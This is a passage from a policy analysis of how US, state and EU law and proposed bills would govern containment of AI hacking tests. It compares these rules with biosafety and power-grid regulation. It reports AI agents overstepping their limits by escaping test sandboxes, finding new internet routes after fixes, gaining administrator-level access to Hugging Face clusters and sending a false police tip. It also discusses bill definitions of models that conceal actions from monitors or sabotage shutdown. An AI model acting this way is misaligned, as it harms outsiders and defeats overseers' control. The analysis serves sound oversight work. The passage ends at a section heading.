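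The deadlines would have made little difference to OpenAI, which went public within two days of the alert that led it to the agents, faster than even the 72-hour rule requires. Slow detection is a bigger problem, because the deadlines run from when the developer finds out. Anthropic discovered its April intrusions only through its own review of transcripts, and none of the three laws requires such a review.

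Even a reportable incident would have produced little information. The California form covers the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use. Arnold and Llerena note that such a report would leave out, among other things, how the sandbox was built, how long detection took, whether there had been earlier warnings, and what would have to change before testing resumed. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and California will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any developer filed a report about the events of 2026.

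### The European Union's duties and their starting point

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the act calls models with systemic risk, to evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. European law therefore requires dangerous-capability testing, whereas the American state laws only require companies to describe it. But Article 55 does not specifically require providers to isolate the tests.

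The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out more detailed expectations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls its Safety and Security chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The code is voluntary, but signing it helps a company show that it complies with the act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years, which could help anyone investigating an old test.

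The cybersecurity duty has the same limitation as its American counterparts. Nearly all the frameworks CSIS compared, including the EU code, contain security measures, which CSIS describes as policies to keep malicious or unauthorised people away from the model and protect its weights. A company could guard its weights well and still run a hacking test with an open internet connection, since the agent's commands can leave the sandbox even if the weights do not.

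The European rules go further on incidents. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, gives a reporting deadline of two days when a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A cybersecurity breach can qualify without death, injury or proof that the model deceived anyone. The intrusion at Hugging Face, where agents gained the equivalent of administrator access to a computing cluster, would be a strong candidate. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* says the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, so a developer has some room to argue that a particular breach was not serious enough to report.

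It is less certain that the European duties reach a model that never leaves the company. *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, by the security firm HackerOne, mentions an exception for models used only for research or testing before release. Signatories must also give the AI Office a report on a model before placing it on the market, which suggests that the duties are tied to market release. But Article 55 requires providers to consider risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. A developer preparing a model for release in Europe would find it hard to argue that its final tests were irrelevant to that duty.

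The research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion is a difficult case because OpenAI never intended to release it. If the exception applies, the European rules covered a weaker model on public sale but not the most damaging model of the summer. Arnold and Llerena criticise American transparency laws for a similar emphasis on deployment.

Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Under such an agreement, American officials could learn about an American company's test from a report filed in Brussels, even if no American law required the company to tell them.

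### Computer-crime law and negligence

Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries. The main US federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030). Its central offences apply only to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. An AI model cannot be a defendant, so a prosecutor would have to show that someone at the developer intended the access. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all intended their agents to attack practice targets. No public evidence suggests that anyone wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's clusters or a stranger's database.

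Carelessness alone does not violate the statute, which punishes reckless damage only when it follows from intentional unauthorised access. A developer would find it hardest to defend itself if its staff watched an agent attack a real company and let it continue, because at some point tolerating the access starts to look like intending it. Restarting tests after an earlier escape, as OpenAI did on 7 July, is more likely to count as poor judgment than as intent.

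In June 2026 the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. The relevant section, headed "Protection Against Criminal Actors", also mentions people who use AI agents to take data unlawfully. The order doesn't change what these offences require, so it does little about accidental escapes.

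Negligence fits those cases better because it doesn't require proof of intent. The injured party has to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused damage. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all preserve claims under other law, although New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits for violations of the acts themselves. The events of 2026 should make future claims easier. A developer can no longer plausibly claim it couldn't have foreseen an agent leaving its sandbox, and courts can compare the developer's conduct with published practices such as checking for internet access before a run.

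Some victims never sue because they don't notice the intrusion. Others suffer mainly financial losses, such as staff time spent on an investigation, and courts in many American states restrict negligence claims for purely financial harm. A lawsuit may also cost more than the damage, particularly for a volunteer who maintains free software. Members of Congress have proposed giving victims specific claims against developers and operators of AI agents that hack, which suggests they consider existing remedies insufficient.

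Under negligence law, a court also decides whether precautions were reasonable only after harm has occurred, and its decision may take years. A developer planning a test for next week therefore learns from the law only that it should be careful.

### The federal position in December 2026

No federal statute imposes safety duties specifically on frontier developers. The nearest thing to federal oversight of dangerous capabilities is the voluntary programme in Executive Order 14409. The order instructs agencies to develop a classified process for assessing the hacking ability of AI models, and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out reading the section that creates the programme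 as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

While the government has access to a model, the order provides for confidentiality, cybersecurity, protection against insiders and respect for intellectual property. These safeguards protect the developer's secrets, but the order contains nothing on protecting outsiders from the model during a test. The state and European rules have the same gap, but under the order the government itself may be one of the testers.

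A second voluntary channel is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CSIS reports that CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. After Anthropic's Mythos revealed thousands of software vulnerabilities in April 2026, the White House briefly explored government review of the most capable models before release, but the June order created only a voluntary arrangement. The government has nevertheless been willing to use binding powers over frontier models. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that blocked people who are not US citizens from accessing Mythos and another model, Fable.

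Several bills would go further. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June. According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, it would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, and would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model's development or internal use in an emergency. Among the proposals the firm describes, the Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest to a containment standard. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for the secure use of AI agents, including several layers of protection. The standards would be for organisations that use agents, and it is unclear whether they would cover a developer testing a new model.

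The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* analyses a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte wrote with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. The draft's frontier provisions closely follow the three state laws, but its definition of a critical safety incident doesn't require actual harm. If Congress adopted this definition, that would remove the main reason the Hugging Face breach may not have been reportable.

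The next Congress convenes in January 2027 with a Democratic majority in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the margins as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Many of the new members campaigned on AI, including Scott Wiener, who was the main sponsor of SB 53 as a state senator. But Senate Democrats are four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate, and neither majority is large enough to override a presidential veto. A federal containment rule would therefore need Republican votes and probably President Trump's signature. Some Republican support is conceivable, since a new House caucus on AI safety has members from both parties.

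States may act sooner, but federal law can preempt, or override, state law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December, an executive order created a task force to challenge such laws in court. The Great American AI Act would block for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and the Future of Privacy Forum expects the effect to be greatest on laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The Act would almost certainly also block a state rule on how developers isolate their tests.

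Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal law. A state could then still impose a containment requirement that Congress had left out.

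## What compulsory containment has achieved in laboratories and power grids

No law yet sets a containment standard for AI tests, so evidence on whether one would work must come from other fields. The United States has two long-running examples. Since 2003, laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens have had to register with a federal programme and admit its inspectors. Electricity companies have faced binding cybersecurity standards since the federal energy regulator approved the first set in 2008. Both regimes changed how organisations behave, but it is much harder to establish whether they also reduced escapes and break-ins.

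### Biosafety levels and the Select Agent regulations

American laboratories use four biosafety levels (BSL), and each adds precautions to the one below. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, summarises them along these lines:

| Level | Suitable for | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood organisms not known to consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Lab coat, gloves and eye protection; work on an open bench |
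| BSL-2 | Moderate-risk organisms that may cause disease if people inhale, swallow or touch them | A safety cabinet for anything that may splash or create a fine spray |
| BSL-3 | Organisms that may spread through the air and cause potentially lethal disease | A safety cabinet for all work; respirators where necessary |
| BSL-4 | Organisms with a high risk of airborne spread that may cause life-threatening disease without a vaccine or treatment | An airtight laboratory with filtered exhaust air; sometimes full-body suits |

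The levels come from a manual by two federal health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health. The manual is advisory, and each institution decides which level a project needs. Federal agencies can make such guidance binding on the scientists they fund by writing it into grants, but it generally doesn't apply to privately funded research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). A company studying a less notorious pathogen with its own money is therefore about as free to choose its precautions as an AI developer planning a hacking test.

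The exception is the Select Agent regulations, the only federal biosafety rules with enforceable penalties. A "select agent" is a pathogen or toxin on a government list, which had 68 entries in August 2024, including the anthrax bacterium, the Ebola virus and the poison ricin. The government has to review the list at least every two years.

The central containment requirement, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 73.12 Biosafety*, is short. It requires a written plan "commensurate with the risk", which is a management-based rule, and procedures "sufficient to contain" the pathogen, which is a performance-based one. Most of the engineering detail is in the advisory manual, which the agencies can revise without changing the law.

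### Registration, inspection and sanctions

An organisation that wants to work with a listed pathogen applies to the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run. The application names the pathogens, the rooms, the work and everyone who will have access. Inspectors then visit, and the programme issues a certificate only when the organisation meets all the requirements. The FBI checks the records of each person who will have access, and their clearance expires after three years.

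The organisation usually has to renew its certificate every three years, after a comprehensive inspection, and inspectors may also arrive unannounced. Between renewals, it needs approval to add a room or a pathogen, or to send a pathogen to another laboratory. A few experiments need specific permission, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors might use against it.

None of the AI laws described earlier requires a comparable check before a test begins. But prior approval can be slow. Of the 15 registration applications that the programme reviewed in 2024, 12 had arrived in earlier years, and one that it approved dated from 2019.

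If inspectors find systemic problems, the organisation can join a voluntary correction plan, which the programme monitors. If it doesn't join, it has 30 days to fix the problems before it risks losing its registration. The programme can suspend an organisation when a violation presents an imminent danger. According to *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, a suspended organisation receives a cease-and-desist letter and must stop working with listed pathogens, although it may keep them in secure storage. The health department's inspector general can impose fines.

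Texas A&M University was sanctioned under these powers after failing to report that a worker had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in February 2006. CDC inspectors visited one of the university's high-security laboratories that same month (Claims Journal, 2007) but did not uncover the infection. It became public only a year later, after an activist group requested the university's records. The CDC then halted the university's work with listed pathogens, and Texas A&M agreed to pay $1 million.

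### What the programme's figures can show

At the end of 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program oversaw 230 organisations and 8,902 people with access to listed pathogens. That year it carried out 196 inspections, suspended no one, revoked no registrations and referred one organisation for a possible fine. Its figures for 2025 list 164 completed inspection reports and two findings serious enough to require immediate action. A lapse in government funding limited its staff and operations for 43 days that autumn.

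The programme cites the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most laboratories follow the rules. This may be true, since each laboratory had to pass an inspection before it could start, but a lenient regulator would also report few problems.

In 2024 the programme received nine reports of losses, 273 of releases and none of thefts. Eight of the reported losses were record-keeping problems, and the organisation recovered the material in the ninth. Releases include any worker exposure, such as a needlestick or an animal bite, and any escape from the first barrier, such as a safety cabinet. According to the programme, none of the 273 releases made anyone ill or spread outside a laboratory.

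Claims Journal cites an Associated Press count of more than 100 accidents and missing shipments between 2003 and October 2007. The programme now receives more than twice as many reports in a single year, although the number of registered organisations has mostly fallen since 2015. Containment has probably not become that much worse. Some laboratories in the earlier period failed to report accidents as the law required, and the two counts may define an accident differently. In 2024, 190 of the 273 releases came from unregistered laboratories. Under a containment mandate for AI tests, reported escapes would probably rise at first too, even if the sandboxes improved. A regulator that treated the rise as failure would discourage honest reporting.

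Comparing regulated laboratories with similar unregulated ones would help show what the law has achieved, and the 2024 figures allow a rough comparison. Of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment after releases that year, 876 worked for unregistered organisations. But many unregistered laboratories encounter a listed pathogen by surprise, for example in a patient's sample that a technician has opened on an ordinary bench, while staff at a registered laboratory know what they are handling. The difference suggests that it helps to recognise a hazard and prepare for it, but it doesn't show how much legal compulsion adds.

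Laboratories that deliberately work with dangerous but unlisted pathogens would make a fairer comparison. But in 2007 they had no duty to report mishaps, and no federal agency was responsible for tracking the number of BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, as McCook reported in *Congress admits biosafety gaps*. The programme published its first annual report only in 2016, so outsiders cannot reconstruct a good baseline from the early years either.

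The best argument for the programme is its long-term record. The programme reports no deaths among laboratory workers since 2003, and no illness or death among the general public, from work with listed pathogens in regulated laboratories. This claim does not cover illness among workers, such as the case at Texas A&M. Serious outbreaks from laboratories are also rare enough that a mediocre regime might have had the same record.

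### Twelve years of live anthrax shipments

In May 2015 the Department of Defense discovered that one of its laboratories had mistakenly shipped live anthrax bacteria to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years, according to Security Management's *Containment Strategies* (2018). The laboratory, at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, irradiated the spores to kill them so that others could use them safely, then tested samples for survivors. The radiation didn't reliably kill every spore, and the tests were too weak to reveal this. A private laboratory in Maryland exposed the mistake when it grew live bacteria from a shipment.

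Airtight rooms and filtered exhaust could not have prevented this, because Dugway shipped the spores in a parcel and labelled them as dead. The recipients had no reason to take the precautions that live anthrax requires. Dugway was a registered laboratory, and years of federal inspections had not stopped the shipments. The tests at Irregular failed in a similar way, because there too an organisation relied on a barrier that nobody had tested well enough.

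The regulator, the CDC, had made the same kind of mistake in June 2014, when one of its high-containment laboratories sent incompletely killed anthrax to less protected laboratories on the same campus and potentially exposed dozens of employees. On 11 July the agency announced that it had stopped shipping high-hazard biological material until a review was complete, as Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reports.

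GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) reports that the number of times laboratories failed to kill pathogens properly between 2003 and 2015 is unknown, partly because laboratories were not asked to identify such cases on the Select Agent programme's reporting forms. In 2017 the government amended the Select Agent regulations, which closed a specific gap that had existed for more than a decade. Laboratories now have to validate their methods for killing a pathogen, keep records and send a signed certificate with the material.

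GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a broader audit of the regulator, found that the programme was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw, because the CDC and the Department of Agriculture own some of them. The programme had not formally assessed which activities were most dangerous, so its inspections might not have focused on them. It also had gaps in staffing and training. In Britain, by contrast, an independent health and safety agency oversees such laboratories, and both Britain and Canada regulate all potentially hazardous pathogens instead of a select list.

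The American agencies have since carried out all 11 of the audit's recommendations. The CDC now leads inspections of the Department of Agriculture's laboratories, the department leads inspections of the CDC's, and the programme schedules inspections by risk. These changes are sensible, but they do not prove that fewer pathogens escape. The finding about independence matters for AI because governments test models too. An agency that ran hacking tests, as AISI does, and also policed them would have the same conflict of interest as the CDC.

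### Mandatory cybersecurity for the electricity grid

Congress made reliability standards for the grid compulsory in 2005, two years after a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, develops the standards, which industry experts draft and companies vote on. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then approves each standard or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to deal with a particular problem but cannot write the text itself.

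The cybersecurity standards are called Critical Infrastructure Protection, or NERC CIP. They classify the computer systems that run the grid as high, medium or low impact, and set stricter requirements for systems where a failure could do more damage. For the more important systems, a company has to define an electronic perimeter and route outside connections through identified access points. It must record a reason for each kind of traffic it permits, inbound or outbound, and block everything else. This is close to the controls on outbound traffic that Anthropic and AISI adopted after their incidents, and much of the electricity industry has worked under it for years. Companies also have to check for new security patches at least every 35 days.

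Regional bodies audit the companies on NERC's behalf, every three years for those that run the grid from hour to hour. The 2005 law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, a limit that has since risen with inflation. In 2019 NERC fined one company $10 million for 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards and kept its name confidential. Companies report many violations themselves, partly in the hope of a smaller penalty.

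The early history of NERC CIP shows a risk in letting companies decide how widely rules apply. The first version let them decide which of their facilities were critical, and the strict rules applied only to computers that those facilities depended on. In a 2009 survey by NERC, fewer than a third of the companies said they had any critical facilities. Some were surely right, but NERC's security chief was worried enough to write to the industry about it. NERC later replaced the companies' judgment with fixed thresholds, such as the generating capacity of a power plant.

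A weakness of fixed thresholds is that attackers could target many smaller facilities at once, each below the threshold for the full set of rules. Congress's auditors pointed out in 2019 that nobody had properly evaluated this risk. They also found that the standards did not fully reflect the federal government's own leading guidance on cybersecurity. According to the auditors, cyberattacks had reportedly caused no power cuts in the United States by then, although hackers had cut off electricity in Ukraine. The American record is encouraging, but it can't confidently be credited to the standards, because foreign governments may have been able to cause a blackout and chosen not to.

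Incident reports reveal little here too. NERC recorded no reportable cyber incidents in 2016 but warned that this did not mean the risk was low. Companies had to report an incident only if it compromised or disrupted the reliable operation of the grid. In 2018 FERC ordered NERC to require reports of attempted intrusions as well. The state AI laws define a critical safety incident narrowly, so they may also produce few reports even if the risk is high.

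People in the industry often complain that NERC CIP rewards paperwork. An auditor who visits every three years cannot watch engineers at work, so a company has to prove from its records that it reviewed every patch on time. It may be in violation if it fixed a flaw promptly but lost the record, and a company with mediocre engineers may pass if its records are perfect. The complaint is partly fair, and a rule for AI tests could easily have the same effect if inspectors only read plans. But outsiders need records to learn what happened when nobody was watching, so the better remedy is to keep them and have auditors test some of the controls themselves.

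### Where the comparison with AI tests breaks down

Laboratory rules are closer in purpose to containment rules for AI evaluations, because they are meant to keep something in, while grid rules are closer in the technology they cover. Neither set of rules deals with the main difficulty of an AI hacking test, which is that the AI being tested may be trying to get out.

Pathogens escape from laboratories when equipment fails or a person makes a mistake, and a filter that stops anthrax spores this year will stop them next year if someone maintains it. AI agents, unlike pathogens, can search for a way out. OpenAI's agents found a new route to the internet within days of the company closing the old one. A sandbox that contained one model may not contain the next, so a three-year certificate would give much less assurance for a sandbox than for a laboratory. Power grid operators do face intelligent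 attackers, but most of those attackers start outside the perimeter and have to break in.

Software also changes much faster than buildings. The Select Agent programme approved 960 amendments to registrations in 2024, or about four per organisation. Irregular often has two or three days to prepare a test, and engineers may alter the environment again while it is running. Having to approve each change would halt testing, so a regulator would have to approve the developer's method of building and checking sandboxes instead. Standards can lag even further behind. FERC approved a major revision of NERC CIP in 2013, and companies did not have to comply with it until 2016.

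The government can list dangerous pathogens because scientists already know what those pathogens do. A new model's abilities are still unknown when testing starts, so a list of dangerous models would always be somewhat out of date. Biosafety offers a partial answer, since laboratories are supposed to assess a project's risk before it starts and revise the assessment as they learn more.

Because there are few frontier developers, inspectors could get to know each company well, which is impossible with 230 organisations. But the small number also means that a year without reported incidents would prove very little, and that readers might be able to work out from anonymous statistics which company had an incident. Most of the experts would also work for the regulated companies. The Select Agent programme had trouble finding and training enough specialists even in a field with many universities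 and public laboratories.

AI tests should be easier to contain than pathogens in two respects. First, the models in the 2026 incidents ran on computers that their developers or testers could switch off, whereas nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading. Switching off a model does not undo everything, since a malicious package may stay online, and it would not work if the model had copied itself elsewhere. Second, a sandbox can record nearly everything an agent does. Testers can search old transcripts for intrusions, as Anthropic did, while nobody can now count the parcels of live pathogens that laboratories sent out before 2015.

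## Deciding which tests and organisations a rule covers

The Select Agent regulations apply to any laboratory that works with a listed pathogen, however small it is. Most of the AI bills in Congress use the size of the developer or its models to decide who is covered, then define which incidents count. Those definitions determine whether a law would have applied to the events of 2026. On one reading, one of the bills would not cover the Hugging Face breach, even though its sponsors cite that breach as a reason to pass it.

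### Which developers

A legislator can select developers by their revenue, by the computing power they use or by what their models can do. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would select developers by both revenue and computing power and require them to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, would use computing power to decide who is covered and add duties as revenue and spending rise. Moran has also proposed a bill based on capability, under which the Commerce Department would designate the models able to pose significant risks to national security or public safety (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*).

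| Proposal | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies that offer a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the computing used to develop it would cost over $100 million | Ability to shut the system down; incident reports within 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Incident reports within 72 hours; a public report on each new model |
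| FRONTIER Act, large developers | As above, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Published safety framework, annual audit, registration |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | As above, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers of the models that the Commerce Department designates | Reports within seven days |

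Revenue is easy to check, and a revenue threshold spares small companies. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, defends its tiers by arguing that developers should not all face the same regulation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a company's revenue is only loosely related to how dangerous its tests are. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could train a powerful model without having any duties under the Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act would require it to report incidents, but not to have a safety framework, even if it spent $10 billion, because the higher tiers require revenue as well as spending. Meta might also dispute that the Kill Switch Act covers it, since the bill counts only revenue from the AI system itself and Meta earns most of its money from advertising.

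Computing power is a useful measure because a regulator can establish it before anyone has tested the model. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is becoming a convention. California uses it, and so did a Utah bill that died in the state senate this year, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The weakness of measuring computing power is that better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. The FRONTIER Act allows the responsible official to raise its thresholds but not to lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models that fall below the thresholds.

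The Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in dollars. When cloud prices fall, $100 million buys more computing, so a model that qualifies this year might not qualify next year. To compensate, the bill has the Secretary of Homeland Security update the definitions every year, considering the systems' capabilities among other factors.

A capability threshold matches the danger most closely, but the rule would not cover a new model until the government had test results to justify designating it. A law could avoid this by presuming that a new model is at least as capable as the developer's previous one until tests show otherwise.

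Most of these thresholds would cover the four developers whose models attacked outsiders in 2026, though there is doubt about Meta. Thresholds will matter more as smaller companies train models with similar abilities.

### Which activities

The narrowest option is to regulate only hacking evaluations. These are the tests in which developers most often remove safeguards and instruct a model to attack something. Developers can easily list them, and a narrow rule is cheap to follow.

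OpenAI's models got online during training runs as well as during evaluations, and the two may use the same exercises and sandbox. A rule limited to evaluations would encourage developers to describe tests as training. Covering both should be a fairly small burden for OpenAI, since it already favours training frontier models without live internet access.

Internal use is harder to regulate in this way. An engineer who uses an unreleased model to write software usually needs it to read the company's code and often to look things up online, so isolating the model would make it much less useful for that work. For internal use, the FRONTIER Act relies mainly on risk assessments and reporting. Large developers would have to cover internal use in their safety frameworks and regularly send the government summaries of the risks, much as the state laws require. It seems reasonable to require isolation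 for training and dangerous tests, and reporting for everyday use.

Some harmless-looking tests would still fall between the two, such as the one in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. A containment rule broad enough to cover that test would apply to almost any experiment in which a model browses the web.

### Which testers

Neither bill would have given Irregular or AISI any duties. Irregular does not train frontier models or sell access to them, and AISI is part of a foreign government.

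One solution is to hold the developer responsible for every organisation it sends a model to. Regulators would then deal with only a handful of companies, and a developer has leverage over these organisations because it can refuse to supply the model. But the contractor controls the network, and in Irregular's case the developers thought the sandbox was offline. A legal duty would not by itself have corrected that belief.

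The alternative is to place the duty on whoever runs the test as well. The FRONTIER Act has a structure for this in its rules for the organisations that would assess very large developers. A subcontractor hired by such an organisation must meet the same obligations for its part of the work, and the organisation remains fully responsible. Those rules cover qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality, but a legislator could use the same structure for test environments.

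The main objection is that few independent evaluators exist, and new duties might drive some of them out of the field. That risk depends on which duties the rule imposes. An engineer can quickly check that a sandbox is offline, but an annual audit could be a serious expense for a small firm.

A rule must name government bodies explicitly if it is meant to cover them. American courts usually presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the federal government, so a law that binds "any person" who tests a model might not bind the Commerce Department's testers. Congress cannot easily regulate Britain's AISI, but it could forbid American developers to supply a model with reduced safeguards to anyone who does not meet the standard, which would have much the same effect.

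### Company size or dangerous test

The usual argument for basing duties on size is that a company knows its revenue and computing power, so it can tell in advance whether the law applies. But a capable agent with its safeguards off is just as dangerous in a firm of 20 people as in one of 5,000, and the small firm probably has fewer security staff.

A rule based on danger has a less certain boundary. Some students use AI tools in capture-the-flag exercises to practise hacking, and few people would want a federal standard to cover those exercises. The rule would need to apply only when a highly capable model is run in a risky way.

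A legislator could require anyone running a dangerous test to contain it, and require only large companies to also publish plans and pay for audits. A small evaluator would then have to isolate its hacking tests but would not face requirements designed for companies the size of OpenAI.

### The structured-testing exemption

The posted draft of the AI Kill Switch Act recognises four kinds of "covered incident":

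- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

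Only the second requires harm, but all four count only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The definition of a loss-of-control scenario repeats this exclusion. The bill does not define structured testing, but it defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place "in a controlled environment", simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods to find a system's flaws.

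If a model breaks out of its sandbox during a hacking test and enters a stranger's server, the developer would argue that the exemption applies because the run was still a planned test with a set task. Even if the environment was no longer controlled, and the run therefore no longer counted as red-teaming, the developer would say it was still "other structured testing". The definition supports this argument, because if a controlled environment is one of the features that distinguish red-teaming from structured testing in general, some structured testing must happen without one.

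The government would answer that the stranger's server was never part of the test. On this view, the exemption protects what happens within a test, and a model that has left the controlled environment is acting outside the test. Courts often use a specific term to interpret the general phrase that follows it, so "other structured testing" could mean other similarly controlled tests. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the law by giving any risky run a task and a score, and the words "controlled environment" would have no practical effect.

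Both readings are defensible. The developer's fits the law's wording slightly better, but the government's fits its purpose better. The bill's history does not settle which is right. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*, Lieu and Moran cited the breach in their 23 July announcement as an example of the risks they wanted to address. But the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the intrusion public, so the drafters were probably thinking of the ordinary case, in which testers provoke a model into bad behaviour and nobody outside notices.

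Even the government's reading would not cover every incident of 2026. In the runs at Irregular that Anthropic has described, the models attacked real companies while pursuing the goal their testers had given them, so it is hard to argue that the operator did not intend that goal. The damage was also far below $100 million.

### An undefined loss of control

The FRONTIER Act covers tests better. Its list of critical safety incidents includes "loss of control" of a frontier model and, unlike the state laws, doesn't require that someone died or was injured. It exempts evaluations only in the category for models that deceive their developers, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit the deception. Courts usually assume that drafters who write an exception into one item on a list left it out of the others deliberately. An escape during a test can therefore count as a loss of control.

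But the bill never defines the term, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* repeats it without explanation. It could mean a model has acted outside the limits its developer set, even briefly. The Hugging Face breach would then have been reportable within 72 hours. Or it could mean the developer can no longer stop the model. The bill would then cover almost none of the incidents of 2026, because the testers could still switch off the computers the agents ran on.

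A developer could also argue that tests of unreleased models don't count, because the section on state laws mentions "loss of control over a deployed model" and the bill says that supplying a model mainly for evaluation is not deployment. This argument is weak because the definition of a critical safety incident refers to frontier models in general. A report also has to state whether the incident involved internal use, which would be odd if only deployed models counted.

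Some members of Congress have noticed that the bill does not deal with containment directly. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, called for new containment language and asked the House Energy and Commerce Committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bill was still in committee on 17 September, when Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

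Trahan's rewrite may change the definition. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say that it would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan released a summary on 19 November but had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A broader duty to report "loss of control" would still be uncertain if nobody defined the term.

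### Three escapes under the two bills

The three examples below show the practical effect of these definitions. In each, an agent enters the server of a company that has nothing to do with the test. The third involves an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

| Case | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer's agent breaks out of the developer's own sandbox | Exempt if the run still counts as structured testing; otherwise probably a loss-of-control scenario | Reportable if a temporary escape counts as loss of control |
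| A contractor leaves a sandbox online by mistake, and a developer's model attacks a real company while following instructions | Exempt on the developer's reading and doubtful on the government's; the contractor has no duty | Doubtful, because the model did what it was told; the contractor has no duty |
| A university tests an open-weight model, and the agent gets out | The university is exempt if it uses the model only for academic purposes | The university has no duty unless it counts as a frontier developer |

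Both bills define most incidents by the model's behaviour, so they work best when a model defeats a barrier or disobeys, and poorly when the tester is at fault for leaving the barrier open. The tester's mistake is the easier failure to prevent.

The FRONTIER Act counts the computing used for a model's original training together with any later fine-tuning (further training that adjusts an existing model). Researchers often fine-tune open-weight models to stop them refusing requests. A university that did this to a large enough model might count as having trained a frontier model itself, and a small research group would then have to send incident reports to the government. The sponsors say they are aiming at the largest developers, so they probably didn't intend this.

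It is also unclear whether the company that published the weights would have to report. It no longer controls the copies and may never hear of the incident.

### Whether the law should exempt tests

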